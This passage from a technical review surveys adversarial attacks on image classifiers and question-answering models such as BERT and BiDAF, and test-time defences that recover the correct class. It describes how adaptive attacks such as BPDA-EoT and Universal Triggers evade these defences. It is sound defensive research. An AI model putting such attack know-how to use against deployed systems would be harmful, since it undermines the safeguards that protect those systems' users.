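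Adversarial training also affects rank more directly. It lowers cross-entropy on attacked images, and by the bound above, a lower cross-entropy limits how far down the correct class can be. An attacked image with a loss of 1.0 must have its correct class in the top two, even if the network misclassifies it. This is proved for any image whose loss is known, but whether the loss stays low on new images has to be measured. Yan's 72% top-2 accuracy under PGD-20 suggests that it often does. Small gaps would then explain why the top two classes swap so easily, and limited movement would explain why the correct class rarely falls much further. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation directly.

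An adversarially trained network's ranking contains information below first place. Seguin and colleagues trained new networks to copy the logits of an adversarially trained one on clean images, after shuffling all but the highest few logits for each image. Keeping the top three in place preserved almost 80% of the robustness acquired by a copy trained on unshuffled logits, and preserving 99% required keeping the top seven. This doesn't show that a selector could use the information to find the correct class.

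### Undefended networks under a full-strength attack

In the same study, the networks with ordinary training had 94.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0% under two of AutoAttack's four attacks. When an attack causes every image to be misclassified within the limit, it may cross the decision boundary early and use most of its allowance moving further past it. In the worked example, the wrong class has a probability above 99.9% after four steps.

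Zhang and colleagues measured the rank of the correct class after attacks on an undefended ResNet-50, using 1,000 images with ImageNet's classes, an $L_\infty$ limit of 16/255 and 20 steps. After an attack with cross-entropy loss, the correct class had an average rank of 753 out of 1,000, which is worse than the roughly 500 expected from a random ordering. With the CW loss, which lowers the correct class and raises only the leading wrong one, the average rank was 391.

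They also varied how evenly the attack pushed up the wrong classes, by dividing the logits by a constant called the temperature before applying softmax. In the worked example, the third class gets about 5% of the upward push at a temperature of 1 and 32% at a temperature of 4. On ResNet-50 the average rank of the correct class was 77 at a temperature of 1/100, 753 at 1 and 988 at 4. The network and the limit were the same throughout, so this is the best experimental support for the mechanism: an attack that concentrates on one rival leaves the correct class higher than an attack that raises many. (The CW comparison is less secure, because the paper gives CW's average rank as 391 in one place and 56 in another.)

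### The easiest class to reach is not always the runner-up

The account so far has assumed that the class with the second-highest logit is the one that overtakes. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, show that this can be wrong. For a linear classifier, the smallest $L_2$ change that brings wrong class $i$ level with the correct class $y$ is

$$d_i = \frac{z_y - z_i}{\|\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\|}$$

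The numerator is the gap between the top class's score and another class's score, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which changing the input can close that gap. If the runner-up is 1 behind with a rate of 1, its distance is 1. A class that is 4 behind with a rate of 8 has a distance of only 0.5, so a smaller change to the input can close its gap.

Melamed and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers. They also prove that neural networks behave almost linearly at the relevant scale, but only for two-layer networks under restrictive conditions, including training data confined to a low-dimensional subspace. For larger robust networks, they rely on measurements, which show that the gradient changes little along random directions and more along adversarial ones.

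The MALT attack computes the ratio for the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes, then targets the nine that look closest. AutoAttack's targeted attacks take the nine with the highest logits. On two ImageNet images where AutoAttack failed, MALT succeeded with classes ranked 18th and 52nd. Such cases are rare. Across five robust ImageNet networks, MALT lowered accuracy by 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points more than AutoAttack, or at most three images in 5,000. The clean ranking is therefore a good but imperfect guide to which class will overtake the correct one.

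If an attack stops as soon as any class overtakes the correct one, the correct class's rank doesn't depend on which class that is, by the proof at the start of this section. But an unexpected winning class does change the selector's task. A candidate list built from the clean image's top few classes could omit it, while a list built from the attacked image would include both it and the correct class, which may look nothing alike.

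## Experiments that recover the class from the model's own scores

Even when an attack pushes the correct class too far down the ranking for any short candidate list to contain it, it may still be possible to identify the class from the scores. If an attack reliably moved the correct class to last place, for example, a selector could find it as easily as if it were always second. The methods in this section use only the attacked model's own outputs or internal features. They recover the correct class far more often than chance, so attacked scores retain information about it. However, most of the experiments used attackers who did not account for the recovery step.

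### Mapping attacked logits back to the label

Li, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits*, trained a small network to turn an attacked image's logits back into the original label. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who measured ranks on Places365.) The method doesn't use the image itself:

1. Attack every training image, for example with PGD.
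2. Run the clean and attacked versions through the classifier, which stays unchanged, and record both sets of logits.
3. Train a two-layer network, the corrector, to predict the correct label from either set. It has 10,000 hidden units, and 30% of its training examples are clean, so that it learns to leave good predictions alone.
4. At test time, pass every image's logits through the corrector and choose the class with the highest corrected logit.

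The main test used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and ten steps of PGD with an $L_\infty$ limit of 16/255.

| Classifier | Clean | Clean, corrected | PGD | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 73.48% | 69.43% | 0.04% | 67.47% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 73.85% | 0.00% | 72.39% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.47% | 72.20% | 0.01% | 88.29% |

The corrector is a selector whose candidates are all 1,000 classes, so coverage is always 100%. It lowers accuracy on clean images by only two to four points.

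The attacker in this test had full access to the classifier but ignored the corrector. Li and colleagues did not test any attack on the corrector itself, and they leave open whether there are attacks it can't correct.

Changing to another standard attack was often enough to defeat it. They trained a separate corrector for each of four attacks on ResNet-50 and tested every combination on 1,000 images that the network had classified correctly. (MIM is a version of PGD with momentum and no random start.)

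| Corrector trained on | PGD images recovered | MIM images recovered | DeepFool images recovered | CW images recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 75.4% | 85.7% | 54.5% | 10.3% |
| MIM | 70.3% | 87.8% | 52.7% | 9.1% |
| DeepFool | 0.0% | 0.1% | 76.1% | 19.2% |
| CW | 4.4% | 5.2% | 73.5% | 66.8% |

A corrector trained on PGD recovered the correct class for 75.4% of PGD images but only 10.3% of CW images. One trained on DeepFool recovered it for none of the PGD images. A corrector trained on CW reduced accuracy on clean images from 100% to 82.8%.

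To find out what the correctors relied on, Li and colleagues calculated how strongly each input logit affected the correctors' output. For DeepFool, the most influential logit always belonged to the correct class, which makes sense because DeepFool usually leaves that class in second place. For PGD, the most influential logits belonged to a few fixed classes, above all "manhole cover", whatever the image showed. Lowering those few logits by 20 almost always made the correction fail. The corrector had therefore learned the pattern that PGD leaves in this network's logits. A rule learned from DeepFool presumably promotes a class near the top, which is useless when PGD has pushed the correct class hundreds of places down.

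### Adding noise and seeing which class gains

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, started from the idea that an attack's perturbation fits one image so closely that random noise partly undoes it. On the CIFAR-10 network they used for most of their analysis, adding noise to an attacked image raised the correct class's probability faster than that of any other class except the predicted one. The correct class generally still didn't rank first, so they measured how the noise changed the logits instead of relying on the prediction for the noisy image.

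The difference between two classes' logits is their log-odds. If $a$ is the predicted class, $c$ is another class and $\eta$ is the noise, the change in log-odds is

$$g_{a,c}(x,\eta) = \big[z_c(x+\eta) - z_a(x+\eta)\big] - \big[z_c(x) - z_a(x)\big]$$

Some pairs of classes are more sensitive to noise than others, so the method compares each change with what is normal for that pair:

1. For clean training images of class $a$, measure the mean $\mu_{a,c}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{a,c}$ of the change for every other class $c$.
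2. For a new input, average the change over many noisy copies, subtract $\mu_{a,c}$ and divide by $\sigma_{a,c}$.
3. Subtract a threshold, set so that only about 1% of clean images trigger a false alarm.
4. If every result is negative, keep the prediction. Otherwise, output the class with the largest result.

Suppose an attacked photograph of a cat has logits of 9 for "dog", 3 for "fox" and 2 for "cat", and that noise changes these to 7, 3.5 and 3 on average. "Fox" gains 2.5 on "dog", and "cat" gains 3. On clean dog photographs, the typical gains are 1.5 for "fox" and 0.5 for "cat", with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. The standardised gains are therefore (2.5 − 1.5)/0.5 = 2 for "fox" and (3 − 0.5)/0.5 = 5 for "cat". With a threshold of 3, the method outputs "cat", although "cat" ranks third and "dog" is still far ahead on the noisy copies.

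The table gives the accuracy of this method on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Without the method, the three networks' accuracy under PGD was 2.6%, 3.9% and 14.5%. The last column gives the accuracy of adversarially trained versions of the same networks for comparison.

| Network | Clean | PGD, attacker ignores the method | PGD, attacker plans for the method | Adversarially trained version under PGD |
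|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 96.0% | 92.7% | 56.0% | 55.2% |
| 7-layer network | 93.6% | 89.5% | 56.6% | 44.4% |
| 4-layer network | 71.0% | 67.6% | 56.5% | 40.4% |

These figures come from a more elaborate version of the method, in which Roth and colleagues replaced the rule in the last step with a set of small classifiers trained on the standardised gains of attacked images. They found that this improved accuracy, so the simple rule would do less well. The clean figures in the table are for the attacker who ignores the method. On ImageNet, Roth and colleagues reported only how often the test detected an attack, which was over 99% for five networks at a limit of 2/255, and not how often it recovered the correct class.

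The method transferred to new attacks better than logit correction did, although the two were tested on different datasets. The classifiers were trained only on $L_\infty$ PGD, but their accuracy on the 7-layer network was 92.9% under an $L_2$ version of PGD and 77.9% under CW.

To simulate an attacker who anticipates the method, Roth and colleagues averaged the loss over 100 noisy copies of the image at each step of PGD, which favours perturbations that survive noise. This removed nearly all of the WideResNet's advantage over adversarial training, and later attacks bypassed the test.

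They also found that the path from the clean image to the attacked one crosses the decision boundary 43% of the way along, on average. More than half of PGD's perturbation therefore moved the image further past the boundary, as might be expected from the account of undefended networks in the previous section.

### Comparing the scores before and after purification

Raising the cross-entropy loss directly pushes down only the correct class's logit. The correct class should therefore be the one whose logit falls most between the clean image and the attacked one, though identifying it this way requires the clean image. Xuan, Zhu and Li (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Robustness Through Adversarial Logit Update*, found this pattern in 99.69% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10.

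A deployed system doesn't have the clean image, so their method, Adversarial Logit Update (ALU), estimates it with a purifier, which is a model that tries to remove the perturbation. They used a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it from that code. The procedure is:

1. Train the VAE on clean images only.
2. For a new input $x'$, adjust the code by gradient descent until the rebuilt image $\hat{x}$ matches the input as closely as possible. The VAE has learned to build only clean images, so $\hat{x}$ should leave out most of the perturbation.
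3. Run both images through the classifier and add up the absolute changes in the logits. If the total is below a level that covers 99.5% of clean training images, treat the input as clean and use the top prediction for $\hat{x}$.
4. Otherwise, choose the class whose logit rises most after purification:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i \big[z_i(\hat{x}) - z_i(x')\big]$$

Step 2 only cleans the input, while step 4 rescores every class. Xuan and colleagues tested the two effects separately in a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10 with a simpler purifier. Under PGD-20, the classifier's accuracy was 0%. It rose to 18% when they took the top class after purification, and to 70% when they took the class whose score had increased most. Under AutoAttack, the corresponding accuracies were 0%, 55% and 78%. This is good evidence that the original scores still help identify the correct class after purification,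 even though their top class is wrong.

The VAE version raised an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD-20 from 0% to 64.52%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 93.85% to 79.34%, partly because VAEs blur images. To reduce this loss, Xuan and colleagues trained a new classifier on the VAE's outputs. Its accuracy was 89.25% on clean images, 97.97% under PGD-20 and 89.72% under AutoAttack.

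These attacks followed gradients through both the VAE and the classifier, which is why the paper calls them fully white-box. They may not have been the strongest available, because the ordinary ResNet-50 with ALU did better under AutoAttack (72.03%) than under PGD-20. AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD and should be harder to resist.

Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that ALU is vulnerable to BPDA-EoT, an attack that approximates gradients through steps that block them and averages over any randomness. The attack alters the image so that the VAE can't recover the clean version, a weakness that an earlier re-evaluation had found in other test-time defences. To avoid this, Xuan and colleagues propose feeding the classifier from one of the VAE's inner layers. They also accept that an attacker could avoid making the correct class's logit fall most, but report that such attacks are slower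 and succeed less often.

### Test-time defences for CLIP

CLIP is an image-text model that classifies a photograph by comparing it with a short text for each class. It converts the photograph and each text into a list of numbers, called a feature, and chooses the class whose text feature is closest in direction to the image feature. These similarities in direction take the place of logits.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, observed what happens to the image feature when the image is cropped, blurred, compressed or otherwise changed. A clean image's feature moves in various directions, while an attacked image's feature moves mostly in one. They suggest that this shared direction leads back towards the correct class. Their method, Directional Bias-guided Defense (DBD), works as follows:

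1. Make many altered copies of the image and keep those on which CLIP's prediction is most confident.
2. Subtract the original feature $f_0$ from each copy's feature, and average the differences to get $\bar{d}$.
3. Measure how closely the individual differences agree in direction, using their average cosine similarity to $\bar{d}$.
4. If they agree closely, treat the image as attacked and use the feature $f_0 + \lambda\bar{d}$, where $\lambda$ is a setting that controls the size of the shift. Otherwise, use $f_0 + \bar{d}$, which is simply the average feature of the copies.
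5. Compare the new feature with every class's text as usual.

DBD repairs the image feature, and CLIP then scores all the classes again, not just a few leading candidates. Liu and colleagues also describe four other defences for CLIP from 2025, none of which rescores a shortlist. TTC and AOM only alter the input: TTC adds a perturbation meant to counteract the attack, and AOM adds random noise. R-TPT and TAPT adjust the text prompts for each image, which changes the scores of all the classes.

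Liu and colleagues tested DBD on 15 datasets, with PGD limits of 1/255 or 4/255 depending on the version of CLIP. Following the paper that introduced R-TPT, they assume that the attacker has full access to CLIP but doesn't know the defence. They argue that CLIP's parameters are public, while an organisation would normally keep its test-time defence private. This assumption may describe some attackers well, but the results can't show how DBD would perform once attackers knew about it.

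### Why accuracy under attack can exceed clean accuracy

Liu and colleagues found higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones in some of their tests, as did tests of the ALU classifier trained on VAE outputs and of logit correction on DenseNet-121. On DenseNet-121, corrected accuracy was 88.29% under PGD and 72.20% on clean images, so the corrector was right about at least 16% of the images only when they were attacked. None of these accuracies under attack can be the true robust accuracy, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged, which means accuracy under the strongest attack can't be higher than clean accuracy.

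This probably happens because the attacks use the correct label. PGD raises the loss by lowering the correct class's logit, even when the model had already misclassified the clean image. The perturbation then contains information about the label that the model had failed to extract from the photograph. Xuan et al. and Liu et al. both give versions of this explanation. Li et al. compare their DenseNet result to label leaking, in which adversarially trained networks do better on attacked images than on clean ones.

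The same effect seems to appear less noticeably in the ResNet-50 result. The corrector recovered the correct class for 75.4% of the sampled images that ResNet-50 had originally classified correctly. If that sample is typical, those images account for about 57 of the 72.39 percentage points on the full validation set. The other 15 points must come from the 24% of images that ResNet-50 got wrong without any attack, so the corrector was right on roughly 63% of them.

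Roth and colleagues instead defined their untargeted attack as moving the image away from the class the model predicts, whether or not that class is correct. The attack should therefore add no information about the correct label of a misclassified image. In their tests, corrected accuracy under attack was always below clean accuracy, which fits this.

These methods therefore recover information partly from the image and partly from the attack. An attacker can easily withhold some of the information that comes from the attack by not altering images that the system already gets wrong.

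### Feedback from the two leading classes

Only one of the methods in this section was built around the top-k list. Channel-wise importance-based feature selection (CIFS) is the method that Yan justified with the high top-2 accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18. It first appeared in a paper by Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*. An image network's layers contain hundreds of channels, each of which responds to a particular visual feature. CIFS strengthens the channels that support the leading classes and weakens the others:

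1. At a late layer, a small extra classifier makes an intermediate prediction, with logits $u_i$.
2. Take the $k$ highest of these logits and calculate how much a small increase $\delta_c$ in each channel $c$ would raise their sum:

$$g_c = \frac{\partial}{\partial \delta_c} \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} u_i$$

3. Multiply each channel by $m_c = e^{g_c} / \sum_j e^{g_j}$, so that channels with a larger effect get more weight.
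4. Pass the reweighted channels through the rest of the network, which makes the final prediction.

The leading candidates guide the network, but the final prediction can still be any class. Yan and colleagues applied CIFS at two late stages of a ResNet-18 and trained the whole network adversarially. During training, the correct label replaces the first candidate.

They then varied $k$ and attacked the network with PGD-20 in two ways. One attack targeted only the first intermediate prediction. The other used a weighted mix of the losses for the intermediate and final predictions, with the weights that did the most damage.

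| Accuracy | No CIFS | Top-1 feedback | Top-2 feedback | Top-3 feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final prediction, clean images | 84.56% | 87.63% | 83.86% | 83.49% |
| Intermediate prediction, intermediate attack | n/a | 47.24% | 48.72% | 47.59% |
| Final prediction, intermediate attack | n/a | 47.24% | 54.96% | 55.39% |
| Final prediction, strongest mix | 46.62% | 47.24% | 51.23% | 49.91% |

When CIFS uses feedback from the top class alone, an attack can succeed by fooling the intermediate prediction. CIFS then strengthens the channels for the wrong class, and final accuracy is no higher than intermediate accuracy. With feedback from the top two classes, the correct class's channels usually stay active and the later layers correct some of the intermediate errors, so final accuracy is about six points higher than intermediate accuracy under the same attack.

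An attacker who also takes the final prediction into account removes more than half of this improvement. Attacking the final prediction alone left accuracy at 52.64%, and the strongest mix left it at 51.23%. Three candidates do better than two under the intermediate attack but worse under the strongest mix, so which value of $k$ looks best depends on the attack.

This attacker knew about CIFS and had access to all of its parts, so the test was harder than the ones for logit correction and DBD. The improvement was also much smaller, at 4.6 points over the network without CIFS. A perfect selector choosing between that network's top two classes would have gained 25 points. The two gains are only roughly comparable because the CIFS network was trained separately and has its own ranking of the classes.

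Even this modest gain may come more from training than from recovering the correct class. Adversarially trained networks often become less robust late in training as they overfit, and the figures above come from the end of training. When Yan and colleagues compared each network at its most robust point, accuracy under 100-step PGD was 49.76% with CIFS and 49.47% without it. CIFS lowered accuracy from 54.17% to 52.03% on a larger WideResNet, and from 48.83% to 43.65% when they trained the ResNet-18 with TRADES.

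## Experiments that rescore candidates with separate evidence

An attack on one model changes the input to shift that model's scores. It isn't designed to cause the same mistake in a second scorer that relies on different evidence. In the running example, the model's top-1 accuracy under attack was 47%, but the correct answer was among its top two candidates for 72% of attacked inputs. A selector that the attack doesn't affect would raise accuracy to about 65% if it picked the correct answer in 90% of those cases.

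The two scorers are unlikely to be completely independent, because both receive the same altered input. The transferred examples that Ozbulak and colleagues collected show that a perturbation built for one network can fool others. Some inputs are also hard for any method, whether or not they are attacked. How much a selector helps therefore depends on how separate its evidence is from the attacked model's. The selectors in the previous section used only the attacked model's own scores and features. The ones below compare names in a text, compare small patches of images, or use a model that generates images.

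### Matching names in question answering

In reading comprehension, a model answers a question by selecting a span of words from a passage. It assigns probabilities to the possible spans, so they can be ranked like a classifier's labels. Jia and Liang built Adversarial SQuAD in 2017 by adding a distracting sentence to each passage in a standard set of such questions. The passage still contains the correct answer, but models often choose a span from the added sentence.

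Majumder, Samant and Durrett (2021), in *Model Agnostic Answer Reranking System for Adversarial Question Answering*, tried to recover the correct answer by checking which candidate's sentence mentions the same names as the question. Their method, MAARS, needs no retraining of the base model:

1. Take the base model's 10 most probable spans, splitting any that run across two sentences.
2. Find the sentence that contains each span.
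3. Run a named-entity tagger, a program that marks the names of people, places and organisations, on the question and on each of these sentences. Collect the words inside the marked names.
4. Score each sentence $l$ by how many of these words it shares with the question $q$:

$$SC(l) = |N(l) \cap N(q)|$$

5. Output the span whose sentence has the highest score. If several spans tie, keep the base model's order.

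Suppose the question is "Where did Ada Lovelace meet Charles Babbage?" and the passage includes "Ada Lovelace met Charles Babbage at a party in London." An attacker adds "Grace Hopper met Howard Aiken at a party in Boston." The model now ranks "Boston" first and "London" second. The question's name words are Ada, Lovelace, Charles and Babbage. The original sentence contains all four and the added one contains none, so MAARS outputs "London". (The example is invented.)

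Majumder and colleagues tested MAARS with BERT, a pretrained language model, and with BiDAF, an older, weaker network. They also compared it with two defences that need special training, QAInfoMax and SLN. The table gives F1 scores, which measure how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one. AddSent is one of two versions of Adversarial SQuAD.

| Model | Clean | AddSent |
|---|---|---|
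| BERT | 89.4 | 40.9 |
| BERT with QAInfoMax | 87.7 | 41.8 |
| BERT with MAARS | 80.2 | 61.2 |
| BiDAF | 72.4 | 21.4 |
| BiDAF with SLN | 72.3 | 22.8 |
| BiDAF with MAARS | 72.3 | 45.4 |

Counting shared names helped far more than either trained defence. On AddOneSent, the other version of the dataset, MAARS raised BERT's F1 from 54.6 to 71.3.

With BERT, MAARS gains 20.3 points on each attacked input, on average, and loses 9.2 on each clean one. If a share $a$ of all inputs is under attack, the method pays only when $20.3a > 9.2(1-a)$, which means

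$$a > \frac{9.2}{9.2 + 20.3} \approx 0.31$$

Reranking therefore improves BERT's average F1 only if attackers alter more than about 31% of inputs. If they altered 5%, MAARS would lower the average by nearly eight points.

Attacked examples made up 44% of the test set (787 attacked, 1,000 clean), which is above this threshold, so MAARS raised the overall average from 68.0 to 71.8. Under exact-match scoring, which gives no credit for partly correct answers, the break-even point shifts to 38% on AddSent and 42% on AddOneSent. On AddOneSent, the overall exact-match average rose by only 0.6 points.

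For BiDAF, the break-even point is below 1%, because MAARS barely lowered its score on clean passages. Majumder and colleagues suggest that BiDAF relies more on matching words than BERT does, so its choices already tend to agree with the reranker's. BERT's ranking on clean passages is also right much more often, so there is less to gain from overruling it. MAARS uses the base model's order only to break ties, so one extra shared word is enough to override BERT's choice, however confident BERT was.

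MAARS can choose the wrong answer on genuine text. One question was how long the fighting lasted in the Seven Years War. According to the passage, the fighting in North America was largely over in six years, but MAARS took its answer from another sentence, which scored higher because it contained the name "Seven Years' War". Another question was how an attempt to set up a Scottish Assembly went in 1979. The attempt failed, but MAARS answered "Scottish devolution referendum", since it takes no account of what kind of answer the question needs. It also can't choose between spans in the same sentence, such as three different membership figures for a church, and leaves that choice to the base model.

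An F1 of 61.2 on AddSent doesn't show how many of the remaining errors came from missing candidates and how many from MAARS's choices.

The gains were smaller against Universal Triggers, a set of fixed phrases that Wallace and colleagues designed in 2019 to draw out a particular answer from any passage. The phrase for "why" questions ends with the attacker's target answer, "to kill american people". MAARS raised BiDAF's F1 from 74.4 to 76.3 on "who" questions, from 80.1 to 81.8 on "when" questions and from 63.5 to 68.8 on "where" questions, but F1 on "why" questions fell slightly, from 51.9 to 51.6. Majumder and colleagues didn't test BERT with MAARS here because the triggers, which were probably made for BiDAF, had not lowered BERT's accuracy.

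Majumder and colleagues argue that if a rule this simple beats published defences, Adversarial SQuAD is a weak test, and good results on it may only mean that a defence has learned a similar rule. This seems right. Both sets of distractors existed before MAARS, so neither was designed to defeat it, and a distractor that repeated the names in the question would remove the difference that MAARS depends on.

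### Matching patches in images

In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) built a nearest-neighbour classifier from ResNet-50. It represents each image by the 2,048 numbers, or features, that the network computes just before its final classification layer. It labels a new image with the most common class among the 20 training images whose features are closest.

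Whole-image features can mislead. In one example, a photograph of an ibex against a cloudy sky had parachute scenes as its nearest neighbours. Nguyen and colleagues therefore added a step that reorders the 50 nearest images by comparing small parts of them, and then takes the most common class in the new top 20. They tried two versions, both of which divide the new image into a 7 × 7 grid of patches:

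- EMD-Corr gives each patch a weight for its importance and calculates the earth mover's distance (EMD), which is the lowest total cost of shifting the weights of one image's patches onto the other's. Shifting weight between two patches costs more when their features differ. Only the five pairs that exchange the most weight count towards the score.
- CHM-Corr uses a separate network, CHM, to find the patch in the training image that corresponds to each patch in the new one. It then keeps the most important patches and adds up the similarities of the five best-matching pairs.

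They tested both on Adversarial Patch, a set of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a small printed-looking patch designed to make ResNet-50 predict "toaster". DAmageNet contains the same number of photographs, with adversarial perturbations meant to fool many classifiers.

| Images | ResNet-50 | Nearest neighbours | EMD-Corr | CHM-Corr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 76.13% | 74.77% | 74.93% | 74.40% |
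| Adversarial Patch | 55.04% | 59.30% | 59.43% | 59.86% |
| DAmageNet | 5.93% | 7.59% | 8.16% | 8.10% |

On Adversarial Patch, EMD-Corr is 4.39 points more accurate than ResNet-50, but 4.26 of those points come from replacing the final layer with nearest neighbours. Reranking adds the other 0.13 points, and it adds 0.56 with CHM-Corr. Reranking can work as intended on single images, as when EMD-Corr matched a hen's head and neck rather than the toaster patch on the image, but such corrections made little difference to overall accuracy.

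The first of two likely reasons is that the evidence isn't very separate. EMD-Corr takes its patch features from the same ResNet-50, one step before the network averages them into whole-image features. A small printed patch may leave features from distant parts of the image mostly intact, but a perturbation spread over the whole image can disturb all of them, which would explain the very low accuracy on DAmageNet.

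The second reason is that the candidates may include too few images of the correct class. The candidates are training images, and the final answer depends on a vote among 20 of them. If the attacked whole-image features retrieve 30 toasters and only 5 hens, a perfect reranker can put the hens in the first five places, but toasters can still take the other 15 and win the vote.

The toaster patch targeted ResNet-50's output, and neither dataset was designed to fool the reranker, so these results apply to an attacker who ignores it.

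Patch matching did better on faces. A face identification system compares a photograph with a gallery of known faces and returns the closest match. In Phan and Nguyen (2021), in *DeepFace-EMD*, the first stage ranks the gallery by the cosine distance between whole-face features. The second stage reorders the closest 100 photographs using a weighted mix of the patch-wise and whole-face distances,

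$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{EMD}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{cosine}}$$

with $\alpha = 0.7$. MAARS discards the base model's scores except in ties, but this formula keeps them. When Phan and Nguyen used the patch-wise distance alone on ordinary photographs, the share of correct first matches fell to 95%, from about 98.5% with the best mixtures.

The attacked images came from TALFW, which contains 4,069 photographs from a standard collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). The photographs have perturbations that cause errors in face verifiers, which decide whether two photographs show the same person. The table gives the share of photographs for which the first match was the right person.

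| Network | First stage only | With reranking | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 93.49% | 96.64% | 48% |
| CosFace | 96.49% | 99.07% | 74% |
| FaceNet | 95.33% | 97.26% | 41% |

Removing half of the errors is a good result, but the test was easy. All three networks identified more than 93% of the attacked faces without help, so the attack had barely worked. The gallery was the full set of 13,233 original LFW photographs, which apparently included the unaltered version of every attacked one. Matching a photograph with its own original is much easier than recognising the person in a different picture. The perturbations also targeted verification, not the patch comparison.

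Phan and Nguyen are unusual in reporting how well a perfect reranker would have done, although only for unattacked photographs. When they randomly cropped each query to 70% of its size, the first stage was right on 87.35% of queries. The correct person was in the top 100 for 98.71%, so a perfect reranker would have reached that accuracy. By the formula for final accuracy, a selector had to be right on more than 88.5% of the queries with the correct person in the top 100 to improve on the first stage. Theirs was right on about 97% of them, raising final accuracy to 96.16%. The same upper limit for TALFW would show how many of the remaining errors occurred because the correct person was not among the candidates.

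Reranking only the top 100 candidates took 61 seconds for 13,233 queries, while comparing patches with the whole gallery took 729 seconds and was less accurate. So the first stage both saves computation and improves accuracy, by removing people whose faces match in a few patches but not as a whole.

### Scoring classes with a diffusion model

An ordinary classifier learns only what separates the classes, while a generative model learns what images of each class look like. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, learn by predicting the random noise added to an image. If such a model also receives a class label, its prediction should be more accurate when the label fits the image.

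Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, turned this into a classifier, the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC), which they first released in 2023. For each class $y$, it adds noise $\eta$ to the image at many levels $t$, giving noisy images $x_t$. The class's logit is minus the average error of the model's predicted noise $\hat\eta_\theta$:

$$z_y = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\eta,t}\Big[w_t\,\big\|\hat\eta_\theta(x_t, t, y) - \eta\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

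Here $w_t$ is the weight of each noise level. If the average errors are 2.1 for "cat", 2.6 for "dog" and 4.1 for "fox", softmax gives probabilities of about 57%, 35% and 8%.

Bayes' theorem justifies this: if all classes are equally common, $p(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of the image given the class. The logit above is a lower bound on $\log p(x \mid y)$, apart from a small constant, so the probabilities are right only if the gap between the bound and the true value is negligible.

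Chen and colleagues show mathematically that an ideal diffusion model would classify an image by its distance from the stored examples of each class. This ideal model had 100% accuracy under AutoAttack, but it was fitted to both the training and test images, so it had effectively stored the clean version of each image it had to classify. The real diffusion model had 35.94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255.

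To improve its results, RDC adds a step called likelihood maximisation before the scoring. This step makes five small adjustments to the image, keeping it within 8/255 of the input, so that the diffusion model predicts the noise better without a class label. It is a form of purification, as in the ALU method of Xuan and colleagues. The complete RDC was correct on 75.67% of 512 attacked images and 89.85% of clean ones. The best adversarially trained network in the comparison was correct on 70.90% of attacked images and 93.36% of clean ones. With only 512 images, the margin of error on the 75.67% is about four percentage points either way.

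RDC combines cleaning with rescoring, and other experiments in the same paper help separate the two. Chen and colleagues tried two versions of the cleaning step, one that averages over all noise levels at each adjustment and one that picks a single level at random. They followed each version with either an ordinary WideResNet or the diffusion classifier.

| Cleaning step | WideResNet | Diffusion classifier |
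|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 35.94% |
| Averaged over noise levels | 2.34% | 73.24% |
| One random noise level | 71.68% | 80.07% |

(The 80.07% is for a slower version of RDC that scores one class at a time. The 75.67% version scores all ten at once.)

With averaged cleaning, the WideResNet almost always failed, while the diffusion classifier was right on 73% of images. This is the best evidence here that generative scoring itself adds robustness. The WideResNet's rise from 2.34% to 71.68% is more worrying, because only the randomness of the cleaning changed. Chen and colleagues argue that randomness makes the classifier's response smoother, and say they accounted for its effect on gradients. The randomness may instead have made the attack less effective without making the images any safer.

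#### How strong the tests were

These attacks targeted the selector, unlike those in the text and patch experiments. Chen and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the complete system, using BPDA to approximate gradients through the cleaning step. They also tried an attack that searches for images the cleaning step would leave unchanged. It was slightly less effective, leaving accuracy at 77.54%.

Computing exact gradients through all five adjustments needed too much memory, so they did this only for a version with one adjustment. Its accuracy was 69.53% under exact gradients and 69.92% under BPDA. They take the small difference as evidence that BPDA is strong enough. That is reasonable for one adjustment, but approximation errors can build up over five. The one-adjustment version was also slightly less accurate than the adversarially trained network, which scored 70.90%.

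Some of the other results suggest that the attacks weren't working well. Under StAdv, an attack that bends the image slightly instead of changing its brightness values, the diffusion classifier without cleaning had 93.55% accuracy, the same as on clean images. Under an attack based on matching the scores of a clean image from another class, RDC had 90.04% accuracy, just above its clean accuracy. As the previous section explained, accuracy under the strongest attack can't be higher than clean accuracy, so these figures are weak evidence of how robust the classifier is.

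There seems to be no published independent re-test of the complete RDC. Its first step is a form of diffusion purification, and re-tests of other such methods give reason for caution. Chen and colleagues themselves measured the accuracy of DiffPure, the best-known of these methods, at 44.53%, compared with the 71.29% its designers had reported. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes two other re-evaluations of DiffPure, which found 46.84% and 45.83%.

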